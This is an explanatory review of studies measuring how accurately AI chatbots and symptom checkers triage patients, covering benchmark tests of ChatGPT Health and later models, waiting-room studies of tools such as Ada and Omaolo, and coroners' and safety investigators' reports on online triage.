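A symptom checker gives a triage level that researchers can compare directly with the reference standard, but a general chatbot answers in prose, so someone must first decide which triage level the answer matches. This step made little difference for the older language models in the 2025 review, because they advised nearly everyone to see a doctor soon. Newer models vary their advice more, and researchers disagree about how to score it.

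### Why a chatbot's answer is hard to score

Hua, Na and Ayubcha (*CARE-BENCH*, 2026) asked ChatGPT-5.5 what someone who felt dizzy should do. The reply began with self-care advice to sit or lie down, sip water and avoid driving. It then advised calling 911 if the dizziness was new or severe, or came with any of a dozen other signs such as chest pain or confusion. It asked questions only at the end, including whether the user could walk steadily.

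Each part of the reply is sensible, but users could interpret it differently as a whole. Someone who had never been dizzy before might read "new" and call an ambulance, while someone else might drink some water and go to bed. Hua and colleagues think the reply should have been a few questions and a brief safety warning, because the user had said too little for anyone to choose a level of care.

Researchers can score a chatbot's triage advice in two ways. They can make the chatbot pick one category, which is easy to score but unlike the way people use chatbots. Or they can let it write freely and have a person or another language model assign the answer to a category, in which case the score depends on the rules for assigning categories. Under a common rule, "call 911 if you have chest pain" does not count as emergency advice to someone who has not mentioned chest pain.

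### Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health

A team led from Mount Sinai's medical school began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, making 60 vignettes across 21 clinical domains. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

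The team presented each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The conditions varied whether the patient was a man or a woman, was Black or white, had a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, and faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance.

Three physicians set the reference standard from clinical guidelines and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90. They assigned one triage level to each of the clear cases, which made up half the vignettes, and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the edge cases that made up the other half.

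The prompt asked for a short explanation, one letter from A to D and a confidence score. It told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. These are the results for the clear cases:

| Correct level for the case | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
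| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

The study's abstract gives accuracy rates of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 65% of the cases suited to home care and under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Readers can easily mistake the abstract's figures for error rates, which makes little difference for emergencies but nearly halves the apparent rate of over-triage.

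ChatGPT Health over-triaged the home-care scenarios in 34% of responses when the message included test results and in 95% when it did not. Most people at home have no test results, so the second figure is closer to ordinary use. However, some of the over-triage was reasonable, because the scenarios included rectal bleeding and blood in the urine after exercise, and the team kept "monitor at home" as the correct answer even after removing the results.

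### The two illnesses behind the 52%

The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of the 32 asthma responses and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses.

In one written case, a 36-year-old with asthma had wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the amount of air the patient could blow out was well below normal and carbon dioxide in the blood had begun to rise. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat this combination as a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health noted the warning signs in its explanations but treated the patient's "still speaking in full sentences" as reassuring, and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

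The ketoacidosis patient was 23, with type 1 diabetes, thirst and mild nausea. When the message gave only symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department all 16 times. When the message also included blood results that confirmed ketoacidosis, 5 of 16 responses recommended care within 24–48 hours instead. Some of these named the condition but cited the patient's normal potassium or steady vital signs as reassurance. Across both scenarios, under-triage was slightly more common with test results than without (56% against 47%), though the difference could be due to chance.

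After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. With them included, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%, compared with 52% for the original cases alone. Both rates depend on which illnesses the team chose, so neither is its miss rate for emergencies in general.

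ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with textbook signs but struggled when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern in mental health. The chatbots gave 23 under-triaged answers, all on 9 of the 28 emergency vignettes. In 20 of these answers, the chatbot described a patient who was deteriorating or could no longer look after themselves but still chose a less urgent level, often because the patient did not intend suicide or violence.

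### When someone plays down the symptoms

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how chatbot advice changed when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. In edge cases, where either of two triage levels was acceptable, the triage level differed from the baseline answer in 13.3% of responses with such a remark (32 of 240) and 3.3% without one (8 of 240), so the advice changed about four times as often. The reported odds ratio for this effect was 11.7, with a wide uncertainty range of 3.7 to 36.6. It comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same scenario, and it is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that the advice changed 11.7 times as often.

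Of the 40 changed answers, 21 became less urgent, so reassurance from a relative seems to make the advice less stable more than consistently less urgent. In the clear cases with a correct level of C or D, under-triage was slightly less common with the relative's remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), but the difference could be chance. Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect, but there were too few errors to rule one out. The data were compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage.

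### Inconsistent crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner that links to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. In the original test, one suicidal patient's message triggered the banner in all 16 responses when it contained only symptoms and history, and in none when it also included normal laboratory results. The team then tested seven scenarios of suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results, making 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for 4 of the 14 vignettes and in 41 of 224 responses.

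The researchers described the pattern as inverted relative to risk. The banner appeared in 23 of 32 responses for one patient who had not identified a method, but for only one of the six vignettes in which the patient had. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) repeats the claim of inversion. With seven scenarios, though, the data support inconsistency better than inversion, since two of the four scenarios without a method never triggered the banner. The banner is separate from the written advice, which was not urgent enough in only 1 of 64 responses to the clear psychiatric cases. Its unreliability is still a serious fault, because nobody can predict when the banner will be missing.

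### OpenAI's reply and the reviewers' objections

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model, Pulse reported. According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, OpenAI said it intended the tool for ongoing conversations in which users add context, and had limited access to it while working on safety. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). When a reviewer made a similar point, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that millions of people use such tools for triage regardless of disclaimers.

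The journal's reviewers had raised some of the same objections. One doubted that the vignettes resembled what people type, and thought that someone in a true emergency would more likely call 911. Another noted that changing the patient's race, gender and circumstances had barely affected the advice, so the 960 responses were a less thorough test than they appeared. The team acknowledged that it had tried no other prompts, but argued that tidy, complete descriptions make triage easier, so the real error rate was probably higher.

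### The retest on later models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 vignettes to six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Flash. They used the original wording or a rewrite in words a patient might use, and asked for a letter or a free-text answer. Two language models then matched each free-text answer to a letter.

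| Message | Answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's language | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The same models under-triaged 17% or 50% of the same emergencies, depending on the format. When the models answered patient-language messages in free text, the judges scored every under-triaged emergency as C. When a message described ketoacidosis symptoms without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately and be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they could not check. The judges scored the main recommendation as C. The scale has no level between "now" and "24–48 hours", so advice to be seen that day had no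 letter of its own.

This is strong evidence against treating 52% as a general rate for chatbots. It is a weaker defense of ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test. In the asthma case with test results, all six later models chose the emergency department every time under the original prompt, whereas ChatGPT Health had failed to choose it in 13 of 16 responses. Without test results, the later models also did badly on asthma, choosing the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs. The physician who checked the retest did not agree that the asthma cases had to be emergencies. If that physician is right, much of what was counted as ChatGPT Health's failure was a disagreement between doctors.

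Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed in an earlier version of the paper that natural phrasing improves chatbot triage, because it had raised accuracy by 6.4 points in a smaller test on 17 scenarios. They withdrew this as a general claim after the larger retest did not support it. The retest also did not clearly support the Mount Sinai team's view that patients' own language makes triage harder, since overall accuracy was highest when chatbots answered patient-style messages by choosing a letter.

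About 60% of the free-text answers made urgent care conditional on information the model had not been given, and 37% included a question for the patient. In real use the patient could reply and the advice could change, but none of these tests allowed a reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment.

### CARE-Bench and the question not asked

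Hua and colleagues built CARE-Bench, a set of 500 cases drawn from online consultations and similar sources, with the patient's information spread over up to three messages. At each point the correct next step was either to ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend non-urgent care or recommend urgent care. The chatbot never saw its own earlier replies, so the test covers changing information but not a real conversation.

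The team tested 11 models on 123 held-back cases, which contained 269 decision points. GPT-5.5 assigned each free-text answer to one of the four steps. In a sample of 120, one human reviewer agreed with its choices 95% of the time and another 85%. Without instructions, the models were right 33% to 52% of the time. A short instruction to answer safely, and to ask targeted questions when necessary, raised this to between 46% and 64%.

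The models were worst at recognising that they knew too little. When the right step was to ask, they did so 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. With the instruction, five of the 11 models performed as follows:

| Model | Urgent cases missed | Urgent care advised wrongly | Professional care advised needlessly or too soon | Needed professional care not advised |
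|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 16.5% | 56.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 48.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 8.3% | 35.0% | 17.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 6.0% | 14.6% | 63.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (a medical model) | 56.9% | 0.5% | 44.7% | 26.0% |

GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in more than half the situations where the patient needed only self-care or a question. Gemini Pro made that mistake much less often but missed most of the patients who needed a clinician. Symptom checkers show the same trade-off.

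The poor result on questions is partly due to the scoring rules, which counted an answer that both recommended care and asked a question as recommending care. Chatbots often combine the two, as in the dizziness reply, and a patient who answered the question might have received better advice on the next turn. Still, a user may stop reading once an answer suggests an appointment, which gives the rule some justification.

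The answers were also limited to about 225 words, which may have cut off some recommendations. Hua and colleagues estimate that longer answers could have changed the score in at most 9% of cases. GPT-5.5 helped to write the cases and their labels, although people reviewed them. Such review can change many labels. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 300 messages that patients had sent to an online doctor service, then checked the labels themselves and changed 38% of them.

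Zhou and Li tested six models on the corrected set. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.475 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common triage levels equal weight. Haiku scored 0.445 on CARE-Bench without the instruction and 0.634 with it. Real messages therefore seem no easier than reconstructed ones, although the two sets use different categories. Zhou and Li concluded that language models could help staff prioritise messages but should not route patients on their own.

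### The same headache in a man and a woman

The Mount Sinai team found no clear effect of gender, but a narrower test found a large one. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models a case of two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, and changed only the patient's stated age and gender. Each model answered each version 30 times. The table gives the share of answers that sent the patient to the emergency department.

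| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes the gap to the suggested diagnosis. These symptoms point to raised pressure inside the skull. In young women the models favoured idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which has no known cause and mostly affects women of childbearing age, while in men they more often mentioned a tumour or other mass. The models rated the symptoms about equally severe in both sexes but recommended an ordinary doctor's appointment for the women. Wong argues that this is a mistake because the condition can permanently damage sight, so the symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause.

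The explanation fits the fact that the gap disappears at age 65, when the condition is rare. It is less complete for Claude's answers about 25-year-olds, because Claude mentioned the condition for every man and every woman. The difference was that Claude also listed a possible mass for 97% of the men.

The test covers one set of symptoms, and no clinician judged which referral rate was correct. The models also had to choose between the emergency department, a doctor's appointment and self-care, and many answers that chose an appointment for women still described it as urgent. The results show that stated gender can change triage when a likely diagnosis is linked to gender, but not how often this happens across the complaints people bring to chatbots. The Mount Sinai test, which covered a wider range of illnesses, suggests that it is not a general pattern.

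### Letting written rules make the decision

Hybrid systems such as Clearstep's, in which a language model works alongside written triage rules, could avoid some of these problems. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, TriageMD, built from 100 self-triage flowcharts in an American Medical Association family guide. One component picks the flowchart that best matches the patient's complaint. A second interprets each reply as yes, no or neither, and moves along the chart only if the reply is yes or no. A third phrases the next question. When the chart ends, the patient gets the advice written there.

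The system, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, picked the right flowchart as its first choice for 84.7% of 2,000 opening statements. A simpler search placed the right one among its top three 95.3% of the time. The system handled 99.1% of 37,200 replies acceptably, including by asking again when a reply was unclear.

These rates are less impressive over a whole interview, because errors accumulate. If errors were independent, a system that handled each reply correctly 99.1% of the time would get through ten questions without a mistake about 91% of the time. After including errors in the first choice of flowchart, about 77% of interviews would run correctly from start to finish. Liu and colleagues propose letting patients choose among the three most likely flowcharts, which could raise that figure, but only if patients recognise the right one.

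Language models also wrote all the opening statements and replies, so real patients may be harder to follow. Liu and colleagues tested whether the system followed the flowcharts, not whether its final advice matched a physician's, so it could do well on the test even if a flowchart was poor.

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a similar division of labour already in use. The non-profit Noora Health supports a programme in which nurses answer questions from new mothers and their families. An earlier AI system flagged possible emergencies faster but raised too many false alarms. Its replacement, TRACE, uses a language model only to pick out the symptoms in a message, then applies fixed rules to decide whether they amount to an emergency. TRACE has processed 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them, with an over-escalation rate of 17.8% and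 no increase in missed emergencies. This is better evidence than a test on invented conversations, but nurses see every flag and can overrule it, and someone using a chatbot at home does not have that check.

### Which models have been superseded

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all of their models named so far. The ChatGPT Health results come from the January 2026 version, which ran on GPT-5-mini. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that OpenAI has since announced a new health space called Health in ChatGPT. The scoring problems will also affect tests of newer models, because any chatbot that answers in prose can give conditional advice.

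Stated confidence may be a better guide to mistakes in newer models. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when its triage was right and 76% when it was wrong, and it did not predict errors within a scenario. *ELICITED* (2026), an interactive test that draws its cases from hospital records, examined severe under-triage, in which a model put a patient from one of the two most urgent of five levels into one of the two least urgent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which both now have successors, reported lower confidence when they made such errors. A service could bring in a clinician when confidence is low, but it would first need to confirm that this pattern holds for the version it runs.

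## Studies of patients with real symptoms

People entering their own symptoms have to pick out the ones that matter, and they are not always consistent. In *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* (Liu, Kaila and Koskela, 2024), 877 patients at 18 Finnish health centres answered the questions of Omaolo, the national symptom checker, before a nurse triaged them. In 19 cases the nurse revised the triage decision to be closer to Omaolo's advice after seeing it, often because the patient had given Omaolo and the nurse different information. *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage* (Chan, Lai and colleagues, 2021) excluded 135 Canadian patients whose answers did not match what their doctor recorded. In the example it gives, the patient had asked the tool for help with violence against women and the doctor had diagnosed an ear infection.

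The main advantage of these studies is that a clinician sees the same patient. But the advice can be judged against either the patient's symptoms or the final diagnosis. If a man with chest pain turns out to have a healthy heart, advice to go to hospital was right for his symptoms but too urgent for his diagnosis. Chan and colleagues judged the advice by the doctor's diagnosis and treatment. In the Swiss evaluation, *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, physicians who had never met the patients set the acceptable triage levels from the patients' answers alone.

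### The main studies side by side

In most of the studies, patients in a waiting room answer the tool's questions on a tablet, usually without seeing its advice, and then get their normal care.

*Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients* (Cotte, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) compared Ada's advice to patients in Marburg, Germany, with the Manchester Triage System, which nurses use to decide how long each arrival can safely wait. In *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department* (Knitza, Hasanaj and colleagues, 2024), each patient in Erlangen was given both tools in random order, though only Ada advised on urgency. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (Önler, Serin and Caglar, 2026) tested the researchers' own app in Balıkesir, Turkey. The Swiss study, at the cantonal hospital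 in Baden, tested SMASS, on which Germany's SmED is based. Chan and colleagues tested their own prototype in two emergency departments and 13 family doctors' practices.

| Place and tool | Patients | Who set the correct level | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marburg, Ada | 378 | Triage nurse | 34% | 57% | 9% |
| Erlangen, Ada | 437 | Two physicians, after the visit | 34% | 53% | 13% |
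| Balıkesir, local app | 2,274 | Emergency doctor | 43% | 51% | 6% |
| Baden, SMASS | 2,543 | Physician reading the patient's answers | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| Canada, prototype, emergency departments | 281 | Treating doctor's diagnosis and plan | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| Canada, prototype, family practices | 300 | Treating doctor's diagnosis and plan | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Finland, Omaolo | 877 | Triage nurse | 54% | 29% | 17% |

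The Canadian rows include every error, but Chan and colleagues reported only over-triage to hospital, which was 27% among emergency patients and 7% among family practice patients.

### Why accuracy runs from 34% to 85%

Part of the spread comes from the scoring. In Baden the physician marked a range of acceptable levels for each patient, and any advice within that range counted as correct. In Marburg the nurse decided how long someone already in the building could wait, while Ada advised where that person should go, so Cotte and colleagues had to match the two scales. They treated the nurse's "standard" category, with a wait of up to 90 minutes, as equivalent to seeing a GP that day or within three days. They therefore counted Ada as over-triaging any patient in that category whom it sent to an emergency department.

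Scoring does not explain everything. Ada advised 96 of the 378 Marburg patients (25%) to call an ambulance. All of them had walked in, and the study excluded anyone the nurses had placed in the two most urgent categories. When Cotte and colleagues reduced both scales to three levels, agreement between Ada and the nurses was barely better than chance (kappa 0.03).

The app in Balıkesir rated 84% of patients as urgent, while doctors rated 54% as urgent. One cause may be the starting position of the app's pain slider. Patients with pain who answered no to all the more serious questions finished by rating their pain on a slider from 0 to 10. The slider started at 5, which counted as urgent, so anyone who pressed "confirm" without moving it was rated urgent. Over-triage exceeded 70% for headache and low back pain, which both used the slider.

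Chan and colleagues suggest another reason for over-triage in hospitals. People who have gone to an emergency department may describe their symptoms as more severe, so the tool gives more urgent advice.

### How many of the errors were dangerous

The tools under-triaged similar shares of patients in Marburg (9%) and Baden (8%), but the researchers judged that the advice could have endangered 5.3% of patients in Marburg and at most 0.16% in Baden.

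The two teams used different methods to reach these figures. In Marburg three physicians reviewed all 34 under-triaged cases and classed 20 as potentially hazardous by majority vote. In Baden one physician classed 210 cases as under-triaged, and two more physicians both agreed that the advice was not urgent enough in 50 of them. Five others then rated how likely it was that the advice in those 50 cases would have endangered the patient's life or health.

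The main criterion in Baden required all five physicians to think harm likely or rather likely, and no case met it. A majority thought so in 4 cases, and at least one physician did in 16. Even 16 cases would be only 0.6% of patients, so the choice of criterion cannot explain the whole gap with Marburg. But the 160 cases that dropped out before the last panel might have added to the total, as might any that the first physician wrongly passed as safe.

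SMASS also had few chances to endanger anyone, because it advised about two-thirds of the Baden patients to get treatment immediately and only 77 of the 2,543 (3%) to look after themselves later if needed. Andreas Meer, the study's first author, founded and runs the company that makes SMASS, although an independent statistician analysed the data. The Marburg study also lists Ada Health among its author affiliations.

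In Finland, Liu and colleagues reported that 97.6% of Omaolo's assessments were safe, using the lenient rule that Gilbert's team had applied to written cases, which counts advice one level too low as safe. Omaolo under-triaged 151 patients, and 21 of those cases were serious enough for an expert group to review. The group found no sign that any patient had been in danger, but five of its nine members worked on Omaolo. The correlation between Omaolo's advice and the nurses' decisions was 0.09, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. A tool can therefore be rated safe in nearly 98% of cases while telling urgent and minor problems apart only slightly better than chance.

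The Canadian figure of potential harm in 2–3% of encounters refers to patients who needed timely care but whom the tool told to stay at home. This happened to nine of the 581 patients (2%), eight of whom were among the 281 emergency department patients (3%). Most of the nine had hand or foot injuries, such as a broken finger or toe, and none of their cases was an emergency.

These percentages understate the risk for people whom the tool reassures. The Canadian prototype told only 71 patients to stay at home, and the nine made up 13% of them. Another 23 of the 71 needed a prescription, a test or a referral. In Balıkesir, the app rated 372 patients as non-urgent, and doctors rated 75 of those (20%) as urgent. The rates should be lower among people at home, who are less often seriously ill, but they show how reliable advice to wait is better than an under-triage rate for all users does.

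Results for emergencies are worse. In Erlangen, where more than a third of patients came with chest pain, Ada gave 31 of the 117 emergency patients (26%) advice that was not urgent enough. Ceney and colleagues found a similar rate, 28%, with written cases. Ada's advice was right for 23% of urgent cases, 11% of routine cases and none of the 15 self-care cases.

Knitza and colleagues also found that Ada's suggested conditions left out a potentially life-threatening diagnosis in 13% of patients and Symptoma's in 14%, which they called alarming. These omissions are a less direct measure of danger than triage, because a tool can miss the diagnosis and still send the patient to hospital. Symptoma's stated confidence did not help identify wrong diagnoses, averaging 79% for those and 75% for correct ones.

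### Ada, WebMD, ChatGPT and physicians on the same patients

Several comparisons have used the same group of patients. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, people waiting at Rhode Island Hospital's emergency department entered their symptoms into Ada. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, Fraser, Crossland and colleagues (2023) later had a research assistant type 40 of these records into WebMD and two versions of ChatGPT. Three emergency physicians read the same records, and a triage level counted as correct if at least two of them chose it. Thirty-seven of the records had enough information to judge.

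| Tool | Agreed with physicians | Unsafe | Too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (2018 version) | 62% | 14% | 24% |
| WebMD | 70% | 19% | 11% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 76% | 22% | 3% |

Among the 37 patients, Ada and ChatGPT 4.0 differed by three in the number given unsafe advice. Only the gap between Ada (5 patients) and ChatGPT 3.5 (15 patients) is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI has long since replaced these 2023 versions of ChatGPT, so the figures are of historical interest. The study also did not test ChatGPT as people use it, because Ada had already asked the questions and organized the answers.

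Fraser and colleagues compared the diagnoses given by the tools and the three physicians with those of the doctors who had examined the patients. On average, the physicians put a matching diagnosis first in 47% of cases, against 30% to 40% for the tools. They included a matching diagnosis in their first three suggestions in 69% of cases, against 50% to 63% for the tools. So even experienced emergency physicians name the right condition first less than half the time when working only from a patient's answers. This limits what better software could achieve with the same questions.

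### The people who are not in the waiting room

Studies in waiting rooms leave out the sickest patients. Cotte and colleagues excluded the two most urgent categories because such patients could not safely wait to fill in a questionnaire. The Baden study excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment, and the Balıkesir study excluded anyone who came by ambulance. In Canada, an unattended kiosk invited people to try the tool, and those who felt very unwell were less likely to do so. The Canadian prototype recognised all ten emergencies in the study, but nine of those were hospital patients, and nine out of nine is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 70%.

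Many other patients were also missing from the studies. In Baden, only about 11% of visitors took part, partly because staff recruited during the day. In Balıkesir, Önler and colleagues excluded from the results 970 of the 3,244 people who registered (30%) because the app did not cover their complaint, most often muscle or limb pain.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns people at home. Symptom checkers are most useful to people who have not yet decided whether to seek care, and everyone in a waiting room has already decided. People at home have milder problems on average, so fewer of their cases will be emergencies and more will be the self-care cases that symptom checkers handle worst. They also have no study staff to ask for help, which 26% of patients in Erlangen wanted when completing Ada's questions.

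The same gap distorts the earlier finding that the Canadian prototype was right more often than the patients (73% against 58%). Chan and colleagues judged each patient's decision by where they had gone for care. Patients who went to an emergency department with a minor problem therefore counted as wrong, but the study left out people who had rightly stayed at home. In the family practices, patients did about as well as the tool (83% against 85%).

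People who stay at home on bad advice are the hardest to find. In the earlier example, the tool misses ten of the 40 emergencies among 1,000 users. Suppose seven of those ten people believe the advice and stay at home, while the other three go to hospital anyway, along with the 30 whom the tool sent there. Researchers who questioned people on arrival would find 33 emergencies, three of which the tool had missed, and would report a miss rate of 9% instead of 25%. If more of the ten believed the advice, the reported rate would be even lower.

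The Dutch study *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application* (Verzantvoort, Teunis and colleagues, 2018) came closer to ordinary use. It put a questionnaire inside the app "Should I see a doctor?", and 6,194 users answered it. Nurses assessed 126 of them by telephone and agreed with the app in 81% of cases. The app under-triaged 14 people (11%), none with life-threatening symptoms, and over-triaged 10 (8%). These users are the right population to study, but the nurses spoke to only 2% of them and could not examine anyone.

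### No harm found is not harm ruled out

Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019), in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, reviewed the evidence for England's planned online version of NHS 111. None of the six studies that looked at safety identified a problem, but the reviewers rated this evidence as weak. Some studies used simulated patients, covered only a few conditions or recruited healthy students, and most were short and small. Studies of online consultation systems generally did not follow people who decided against an appointment. The reviewers found no evidence of harm, but this does not show that the services are safe. They warned against applying the results to a national service with millions of users.

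A finding of "no safety problem" can be narrow. In one of the six studies, a randomised trial of a website for coughs, colds and similar infections, people who used the website were ill for longer than those who had usual care, and had more days with symptoms that were at least moderately bad.

If no dangerous event occurs among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*, at 95% confidence. For the 2,543 patients in Baden, that limit is 0.12%, or up to about 1,200 cases of hazardous advice per million users, even by the strict definition that required all five physicians to agree. A study of 300 people without an incident could not rule out a rate of 1%.

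The evidence has grown little since 2019. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies of real patients up to November 2025 and found four, including the Finnish, Canadian and Dutch ones. All four studies tested tools with fixed rules. No study of a generative AI or machine-learning tool met the criteria, although health services are now introducing such tools. None of the four assessed adverse events or checked whether a tool was less accurate for some social groups. When Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of them, the share of safe advice was 91%, with an uncertainty range of 32% to more than 99%. They described the result as exploratory because the three studies had defined safety differently. They also rated all three as having a high risk of bias, mainly because of how the studies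 had selected patients.

Researchers can count missed cases by linking triage records to hospital records. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* did this for 98,946 telephone triage calls in England and classed 1.7% as potential under-triage. Emergency staff placed 3,003 callers in the two most urgent categories on arrival, and the telephone service had judged that 493 of these (16%) did not need care within six hours. About half of the 493 were admitted to hospital. Some may have become worse after the call, so not every case was necessarily a mistake. The method would also work for online tools, but only where the health service can tell who used them, and many symptom checkers do not ask for a name.

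### What coroners and safety investigators have found

In England and Wales, a coroner who sees a risk of further deaths must report it to whoever could act on it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Chloe Ellis Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2025) concerns a patient who had completed an NHS 111 online assessment. It recorded her use of the contraceptive pill and raised the suspicion of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, but clinicians at Dewsbury District Hospital could not see the assessment. According to the report, the hospital took an inadequate history, diagnosed a viral illness and discharged her. She collapsed at home on 3 September 2024 and died later that day. The coroner thought that access to online assessments might act as a failsafe when a hospital takes a poor history.

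The online tool seems to have worked here, and the failure was in passing on its result. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Mark Simpson Prevention of future deaths report* (2026) describes a similar gap. Simpson had told NHS 111 about chest pain that had lasted about seven hours, but his GP practice had not added the consultation to his medical record.

In an older case, an NHS symptom checker correctly recommended hospital for two-year-old Myla Deviren but suggested that her mother phone NHS 111 first, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Myla's mum left with 'soul‑destroying sadness'*. Myla had fallen ill in the early hours of 27 August 2015 with vomiting, rapid breathing and discoloured lips. Her mother spent 40 minutes on the phone with two advisers, who did not recognise the emergency, and Myla died of a blocked bowel. The coroner found that she would probably have survived with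 an earlier transfer to hospital and proper treatment, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS 111*.

In 2024, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigated online consultation tools, which patients use to send their symptoms to a GP practice in writing. Some of these tools include a symptom checker. HSSIB's *Patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools* (2024) reports that they were not always easy to use and did not always collect the information that practices needed. The investigators held focus groups with 35 patients. Digital Health's *Patient harm linked to GP tech is 'underreported', says report* states that the investigators found the tools had contributed to safety incidents and that harm had gone underreported. HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety* recommends that NHS England evaluate the risks, and includes NHS England's reply that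 it has already done considerable work on the safety of such products.

Three months later a health minister, Stephen Kinnock, told Parliament that such incidents were "very rare" (Kinnock, 2024, *General Practitioners*). Nick Woodier, the HSSIB investigator, had also noted in *Safely managing the implementation of online consultation tools* that few incidents of harm had reached national reporting systems. The low count could mean that harm is rare or that it goes unreported. An incident enters the records only if somebody notices the harm, knows that the patient used an online tool and connects the two. The doctors who treated Chloe Ellis could not see her online assessment, and doctors who cannot see the advice are unlikely to report that it was wrong.

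Coroners' reports are no better as a basis for a rate. Healthcare IT News' *Safety concerns raised about software used to triage NHS 111 calls* lists 11 deaths that coroners had flagged in connection with NHS Pathways, which then handled more than 16.5 million calls a year. NHS Digital disputed the criticism. Dividing the deaths by the calls would give a tiny but unreliable rate, because coroners investigate only some deaths and write such reports only when they see a continuing risk. Even a tiny rate can also mean many incidents. Alamoudi and colleagues note that patients in England sent 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier. One serious incident in every 100,000 requests would mean 83 a month.

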